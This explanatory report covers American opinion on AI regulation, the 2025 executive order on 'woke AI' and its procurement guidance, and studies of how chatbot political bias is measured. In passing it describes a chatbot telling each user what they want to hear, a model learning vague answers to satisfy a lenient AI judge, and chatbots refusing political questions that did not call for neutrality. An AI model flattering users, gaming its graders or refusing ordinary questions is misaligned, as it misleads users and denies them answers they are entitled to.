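Support for regulation is high in both parties, but the gap between them depends on the question. The table compares Annenberg's summer survey with a Vanderbilt University poll, described in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), and a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, described in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

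| Opinion | Pollster | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour regulating AI | Vanderbilt | 61% | 56% |
| Support a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | AI Policy Institute | 64% | 76% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 58% | 80% |

The Annenberg question is about the government's record, so Democrats have a reason to say "too little" even if they have no strong views on AI, and Trump's supporters have a reason to defend the record. In that survey, 31% of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. In the Vanderbilt result, which is less likely to reflect opinions of Trump, Republicans were slightly more in favour of regulation.

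Only 9% of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too much to regulate AI, about the same as the 8% of Democrats who said so. This is evidence against a widespread fear among Republicans in 2026 that AI regulation was censorship. But Republicans controlled the White House then, and they might be more suspicious of the same rules under a Democratic president.

Most Democrats apparently don't reject AI safety checks just because Trump would oversee them. In a May poll of 1,000 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, 82% of voters wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% were opposed (Mitchell, *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*, 2026). In surveys of competitive states and congressional districts, large majorities of both parties also favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI (Voice of the People, *Common Ground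 2026*, 2026).

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, majorities of both parties also said AI is developing too fast, as did 64% of respondents overall, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People can hold this view because they fear for their jobs or privacy, so the result doesn't measure perceived political bias.

Experience with AI also makes little difference. Annenberg found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Groups of this size could differ by that much by chance.

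### Why confidence changed after 2024

The party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI changed between Pew's two surveys. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence.

| Who would act | Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| Government, to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 67% |
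| Companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| Companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 59% |

In August 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government. By February 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely to lack it, a swing of 29 points. The partisan gap in confidence in companies swung by 13 points, but the overall figure for companies does not show this because the parties' changes cancelled out.

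A change in perceived slant is a poor explanation for these changes in confidence. The government doesn't write ChatGPT's answers, so even a sharp move to the right in those answers would give Democrats little reason to lose confidence in the government as a regulator. In late 2025, Brookings also found no sign that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative as politics changed in Washington. When DiGiuseppe and Robison asked that winter, Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, yet Republicans had become more confident in AI companies.

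The change of president explains the pattern better. Presidents choose many of the officials who would enforce AI rules, so a new party in the White House gives its supporters reason to gain confidence and the other party's supporters reason to lose it. AP-NORC, which didn't ask about AI, found that trust in federal agencies in general moved in the same directions and by more. The swing on AI may have been smaller because many people doubt that any government can regulate it. Even under Joe Biden, 54% of Democrats lacked confidence.

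This explanation is weaker for companies, which don't change hands after an election. Democrats may have lost confidence in them because company leaders moved closer to Trump. Brookings mentions that Mark Zuckerberg apologised for "too much censorship" on Meta's platforms and that Apple's Tim Cook gave Trump a plaque on a gold base. This suspicion is political, but it is about executives rather than chatbots' answers. Pew also asked these questions only twice, 18 months apart, and Democrats' fears about jobs could explain part of the change.

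Support for AI regulation can rise in one party while the other holds the presidency. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that between 2022 and 2023, under President Biden, the share of local officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Belief in bias might have contributed to the Republican increase, since complaints about "woke" AI began soon after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. But the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and officials in both parties had heard much more about AI by 2023, which would explain both.

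### The missing experiment

DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest to testing how belief in bias affects policy views. They told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then asked about fear of losing jobs to AI and support for politicians' use of AI. Being told about the bias reduced support for politicians' use of AI. They did not ask about regulation, and people who oppose politicians' use of AI may or may not want it regulated.

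Researchers could test this directly with a similar design, randomly assigning people to read nothing, a claim that chatbots favour the other party, a claim that chatbots favour their own party, or a warning that chatbots often get facts wrong. The warning about facts is necessary because any criticism of AI might increase demand for rules. Everyone would answer separate questions about safety tests before release, a law requiring political neutrality, and confidence in the enforcer. The researchers could also randomly vary whether the safety-test question named Republican appointees, Democratic appointees or an independent body as the enforcer.

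If belief in bias increases demand for rules, people who read that chatbots favour the other party should become more supportive of a neutrality law, and perhaps of safety tests. If it makes people fear censorship, their support for safety tests should fall, especially when the other party's appointees would run them. Both reactions could occur in different people and cancel out in the average, for example if 10 people in 100 turned toward safety tests and 10 others turned against them. Researchers should therefore ask each person the same questions before and after they read the claim about bias.

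The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in support from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level:

*people per group* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To detect a fall from 65% to 60%, a study would need about 1,470 people per group (7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0025). DiGiuseppe and Robison had about 540 per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 8 points. A study with four groups in each party would need almost 12,000 people, slightly more than took part in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's blind ratings.

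Adding questions about both bias and regulation to an existing poll would be much cheaper. The answers could show whether Republicans who think chatbots are biased support safety rules more or less than other Republicans do, but not whether that belief causes the difference.

### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, during an AI summit in Washington. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said there, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

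*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first model is probably Gemini, which drew conservative protests over such images. All three examples are single incidents involving race or gender, whereas tests of slant mostly cover policies, parties and candidates. The examples explain why conservatives were angry, but they don't measure how far chatbots lean in ordinary political answers.

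The order sets two principles for the models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

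Readers in both parties thought OpenAI's answers leaned left, but because the rule includes the word "intentionally," a slant that OpenAI did not intend might not break this part of it. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. If an agency gives a vendor time to make corrections and then cancels the contract because the vendor still has not complied, the vendor pays to remove the model.

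The order does not restrict the chatbots that companies offer to the public. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private AI models function. His administration kept to that preference in September 2026, when the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accusation of bias therefore led to a neutrality rule for suppliers but no general demand for regulation within the federal government.

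### What vendors must show

On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, explained how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) divides the evidence into a required minimum and further items that an agency can request if needed. The right-hand column lists some of the further items.

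| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable uses | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests |
| A summary of the model, system or data, often with training details, known risks and test scores | The model's standing instructions, especially for uncertain or disputed questions |
| Guides for users | The types of output that safety filters block |
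| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Changes made to comply with other governments' rules |

A vendor can satisfy the minimum requirements without testing its model for political slant. OMB lists giving a model pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of an optional test, but sets no passing score. An agency may decide to ask for more when it buys a chatbot for the public than when it buys a tool for summarising cyberattacks, where political neutrality hardly matters.

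Under the optional list, an official checking a model for ideological bias can also ask what its safety filters block. OMB asks only for disclosure here, but an official who already suspects the company of political bias could treat an ordinary safety filter as evidence of that bias.

OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Its guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The guidance encourages but does not require agencies to apply the principles to national security systems. The Pentagon issued its own templates on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the templates include standard contract terms and instructions for vendors, which officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

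### Objections to the neutrality rule

Some critics think the rule gives officials too much power over what models write. Brookings argues that it presents conservative values as neutrality, because the order treats ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of an ideology. OMB's version of the principles leaves out the words "such as DEI", but the order contains them. Brookings also considers true neutrality unattainable, which would make any standard partly a political choice.

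Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, argues that the rule is too weak because OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts. Agencies must add the new terms to those contracts before extending them, but only "to the extent practicable".

Companies also resisted when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a contract clause based on the principles. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the firms with major objections to the revised draft. The draft raised other issues too, such as the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

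GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" from the version it issued in the autumn. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Vendors must still make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and provide their testing methods on request. The government also keeps the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content".

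Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that the government should evaluate models for bias, but that "ideological content" means different things to different people. She fears that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company that produced it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees a similar risk but considers the shorter clause much harder to abuse. Their concern that neutrality requirements could be used for censorship resembles the conservative suspicion of safety rules.

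Stricter testing would address Hickok's complaint but could increase the danger McSherry describes by giving officials more grounds for rejecting a model. Publishing the test in advance and having outsiders run it would limit that danger. The government would still have to choose the test, and that choice can affect the result. Grok, for example, has looked left-leaning in some tests and right-leaning in others.

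## What makes answers seem less biased

Telling a chatbot to stay neutral makes its political answers look less slanted, and most readers seem to like the result. Companies also measure bias in their own models, using AI judges instead of readers. Neither approach shows whether an answer is accurate, and on some questions a more neutral answer is worse.

### The neutrality prompt

In the same study as their blind ratings, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall added a short request for neutrality to the models' instructions and asked readers to judge the new answers. Harrison reports that these answers more often included words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". Readers found them less biased and higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model.

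According to the Polarization Research Lab, the instruction reduced perceived left-wing slant "particularly among Republicans". Perceptions changed less among Democrats, as expected, since they had seen less slant to begin with. Republicans also said they were more interested in future use, though the researchers call the increase modest. One version of the abstract reports more interest among users on average and another mentions only Republicans, so Democrats' interest probably changed little.

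Even with the instruction, people across the political spectrum still saw some slant in the answers, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research.

It is also unclear which part of the new answers made them seem less biased. A model with this instruction might add the best arguments for the other side, or it might keep the same arguments and add that the issue is "complex". To find out, researchers could add only the missing arguments to some one-sided answers and only the cautious words to others.

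### Do people want neutral answers?

In the ratings from late summer 2025, Republicans and Democrats each gave answers slanted toward their own party higher quality scores than other readers did. But Hall reports in Free Systems that Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones. He concludes that Americans generally prefer neutral answers to ones that echo their views.

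These ratings may exaggerate readers' preference for unslanted answers. Readers may call an answer slanted because they think it is poor, and those who agree with a left-leaning answer may not notice its slant and so rate it as unslanted.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance which side an answer would take. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts on 20 issues and had GPT-5.4 write a conservative, a liberal and a balanced answer to each. They also collected default answers from five companies' models. Each of 7,434 Americans read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it or what instructions the model had. The table shows how far people agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). People's positions on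 each issue, not their party, determine which of the two sides they are on.

| GPT-5.4's answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People gave the highest approval to answers that took their own side, which is the opposite of what Hall found. But balanced answers scored only 0.06 points lower than these, or about 8%, among both liberals and conservatives. They scored 0.08 points higher than the default answers among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. These results are a useful guide to what a neutrality prompt might do in 2026, but Stray and colleagues also set the format of the balanced answers, with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Some readers may have liked these answers for being short.

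Balance affected ratings of fairness even less. Agreement that an answer "is fair" fell by no more than 2% when people read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. Readers evidently consider an answer that agrees with them about as fair as one that covers both views. A company that surveyed only liberals could therefore mistake answers that take the liberal side for neutral ones.

Under Stray and colleagues' definition, a neutral answer needs the approval of both sides. They first discard any answer if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. If the figures in the table were for a single issue, all four answers would survive the first step, and the balanced one would win with a gap of 0.01. The first step matters for models such as Grok, whose default answers scored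 0.60 with conservatives and 0.61 with liberals. That gap is just as small, but both sides preferred the balanced answer. The balanced answer won on 60% of the 20 issues, and no other type won on more than 15%.

The averages don't show how strongly some people objected to balanced answers. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. On defunding the police, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

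### How companies test their own models

OpenAI published its bias test in October 2025. It looks for five kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Putting the user's words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating the user's political stance in stronger language |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out a legitimate view when the user did not ask for one side |
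| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a good reason |

The test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. One version of the border question covers security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while another begins, "Our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the sample answers OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

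Most of the bias appeared in answers to emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Stray and colleagues also found that people approved less of answers to charged questions. Tests that use only calmly worded questions may therefore miss the situations where models do worst.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If 5% of responses were political (the lowest share in Nagler's analysis of chatbot questions), fewer than one political answer in 500 would show bias. Hall's readers saw slant far more often. The questions in Hall's study were more contentious than most, but OpenAI's judge may also miss slant that readers notice.

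Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test of whether a model gives equal help to people on opposite political sides. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests for essays, stories, jokes, analysis and other writing on 150 topics. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains the scoring.

Suppose the model being tested separately answers two requests, one for a case for the Democrats' health care policies and one for a case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the answers on evidence and persuasiveness, and judges whether A is better, B is better, or (C) they are similarly helpful. Before writing its judgment, Claude gives each option a probability. Anthropic counts the pair as even-handed if the probability of C is above 0.5. The tested model's final score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

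A pair with probabilities of 0.30 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.58 for C would pass. A pair with 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 would fail, even though C is the most likely choice. A pair that passes at 0.51 counts as much as one that passes at 0.99. The final percentage also doesn't show which side got the better answers in the pairs that failed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic considers similar. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with their usual standing instructions, which call for balance, but ran GPT-5 without any, so that comparison may be unfair to OpenAI. However, Gemini also had none and scored highest.

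Grok did well on this test a few months after readers had rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. Both results can be right, because a model can write equally good essays for and against gun control on request but still favour gun control when someone asks an open question.

Anthropic later reported even-handedness in the technical documentation for Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* extended the paired method to differences in tone. Its test has a model argue for and against matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, then compares the framing and helpfulness of the answers. This could catch a model that answers every request but writes more warmly about one president.

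### AI judges and human readers

Hall argues in Free Systems that companies should not grade their own models for bias, because the models may be unable to detect biases they share and the public is unlikely to trust a company's verdict on its own product. His team also found that AI judges often gave different ratings from readers. Grimmer told Fox Business that models prompted to be neutral gave more neutral answers but "can't assess bias in the same way that our respondents could".

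*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* provides some evidence against the idea that AI judges favour their own answers. It used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both as judges and as two of the six systems under test. Nearly all its main findings on how answers changed with the user's identity held with either judge alone. If one judge had strongly favoured its own answers, switching to the other should have changed the results.

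That check would not reveal a bias that both judges share. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "far left" content but only 2.0% of "far right" content. A judge with the same faults would label balanced answers as left-leaning and miss extreme right-wing slant. Chatterjee (2026) found that the sentiment a news article expressed about its topic affected the political labels from a specially trained version of GPT-4o-mini, but not those from human experts. GPT-4o-mini is now old, so current judges may do better.

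Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Since most pairs were even-handed, two judges would often agree by chance. Researchers allow for this with a statistic called kappa:

*kappa* = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.55, which implies that chance alone would produce about 82% agreement. The two models' agreement was a little over halfway from that level to 100%. These figures measure agreement among models and among people separately, so they don't show whether the AI judges agreed with the people.

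The judges disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one said only that the issue was complex and people had different views, while Claude graded such pairs as failing. A model trained to satisfy the more lenient judge could learn to give vague answers. Human readers may also be too lenient toward vague answers, since the answers they found more neutral used words like "complex" more often.

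MRC Free Speech America rejected OpenAI's results, citing ChatGPT's answers about the 2025 government shutdown. It had asked ChatGPT to say in one word which party was more responsible and then explain, but no one-word choice between two parties can be balanced. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes the same point about questionnaires, after finding that a model gave neutral answers to all 84 prompts when it could write freely. MRC also complained that ChatGPT named several others before Trump when giving credit for the Israel–Hamas peace deal. It said its examples did not fit OpenAI's five categories, but this one could fit one of them, asymmetric coverage.

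A group that campaigns against left-wing bias might reject an outsider's test too, so its reaction is weak evidence of how the general public would respond. The AP-NORC poll is more relevant. It found that far fewer Americans would accept information as factual on an AI's word than on a nonpartisan source's. The question was about facts, but people may be just as sceptical of an AI's judgement about bias.

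Automated tests still have large practical advantages. A company can run one on every new version of a model before release, whereas Westwood, Grimmer and Hall needed more than 10,000 people for their first round of ratings. Anthropic says that testing thousands of prompts with its earlier manual method would have taken too much labour. It has also published its questions and its instructions to the judge, so a critic can repeat the test with a different judge. Stray and colleagues call companies' tests proprietary and opaque, but that describes OpenAI's test much better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's post includes only a simplified version of the instructions.

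Stray and colleagues have released their 208,152 human ratings, which companies could also use to test whether an automated AI judge predicts how people on both sides react.

### When a neutral answer is a worse answer

Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm, although the question did not call for neutrality. Google quickly fixed that answer, but the general problem remains. Hall thinks models should present the main perspectives when a question depends on competing values, and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. An instruction to be neutral about everything does not distinguish between these cases.

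The reader studies offer little evidence about factual questions, because they mostly covered disputes about values. Stray and colleagues deliberately asked about policies such as carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. They expect that an answer both sides can approve of will usually be factual, but have not tested this. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on the research, warns that trying to make models unbiased could make them less truthful.

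Neutrality can also favour the status quo. A chatbot that was neutral by the standards of 1900 might have given half of its answer on women's suffrage to the case against it. Hall makes a similar point about the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 American rule that required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it led stations to avoid controversy rather than give everyone airtime. The government repealed it in 1987. A company under pressure to be neutral could likewise make its chatbot refuse political questions, so OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to count refusals.

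Someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and Hall wants companies to publish how they do this and outside organisations to check that the explanation is clear. He does not want those organisations to choose the answers, because that could impose one group of experts' views on every chatbot. Under his proposal, companies would still make the choices, but the choices would be easier to criticise.

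*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality cannot be fully achieved and is not always desirable. It proposes sorting questions into categories and choosing a suitable approximation of neutrality for each. The sorting can itself be political. For example, some Republicans may lose trust in a chatbot that treats the economic harm from tariffs as settled, but presenting it as an open question may mislead everyone.

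### Alternatives to a neutral chatbot

Companies could instead offer chatbots with openly declared politics. Hall told Harrison that this would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also asked whether it is good for people to choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

Many people would probably choose a chatbot that shares their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning fact-checking bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Across two studies, the left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines, compared with 80% to 86% for the right-leaning one. A correct verdict raised trust in a true headline by about one point on a five-point scale, and an incorrect verdict lowered it by about as much, so people trusted the bots even when the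 bots were wrong. Both bots had to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and a commercial partisan chatbot without that rule might make more mistakes.

A chatbot could also adapt its answers to each user, as ChatGPT already does very slightly when its memory is on. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily in 2024 and found the answers "sensitive to steering". Stray and colleagues' results suggest that an answer that took the user's side would raise approval from about 0.69 to 0.75. That is a small gain for a substantial risk to accuracy, since a user with a mistaken belief would be less likely to hear the evidence against it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall warned in Fox Business that personalisation could create echo chambers, especially if companies train models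 to give users what they "like".

A chatbot that adapts its answers to each user is also harder to check than one with declared politics. Outsiders can test a conservative chatbot and publish its error rate, and its users know what they have chosen. But a tester with a new account may never see the answers that an adaptive chatbot gives other people. If two friends compared answers and found that ChatGPT had told each of them what they wanted to hear, both might trust it less.

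Panels of outside readers would address distrust of self-grading more directly. A panel with members from both parties could show a company which answers look fair to Democrats but slanted to Republicans. It would have to meet regularly because neutrality is "a moving target", as Westwood said at a Hoover Institution event. The answers would also need a separate fact-check, since readers might approve of a balanced answer that is wrong.

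No experiment seems to have tested whether people trust a chatbot more after seeing a good rating from such a panel. Telling people about companies' efforts to reduce bias may not be enough. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general warning that also mentioned those efforts had no detectable effect on how persuasive ChatGPT was. A direct test would show people the same answers with the panel's rating, the company's own rating or no rating. Some answers would contain factual errors, to test whether a good rating makes people less likely to notice them.
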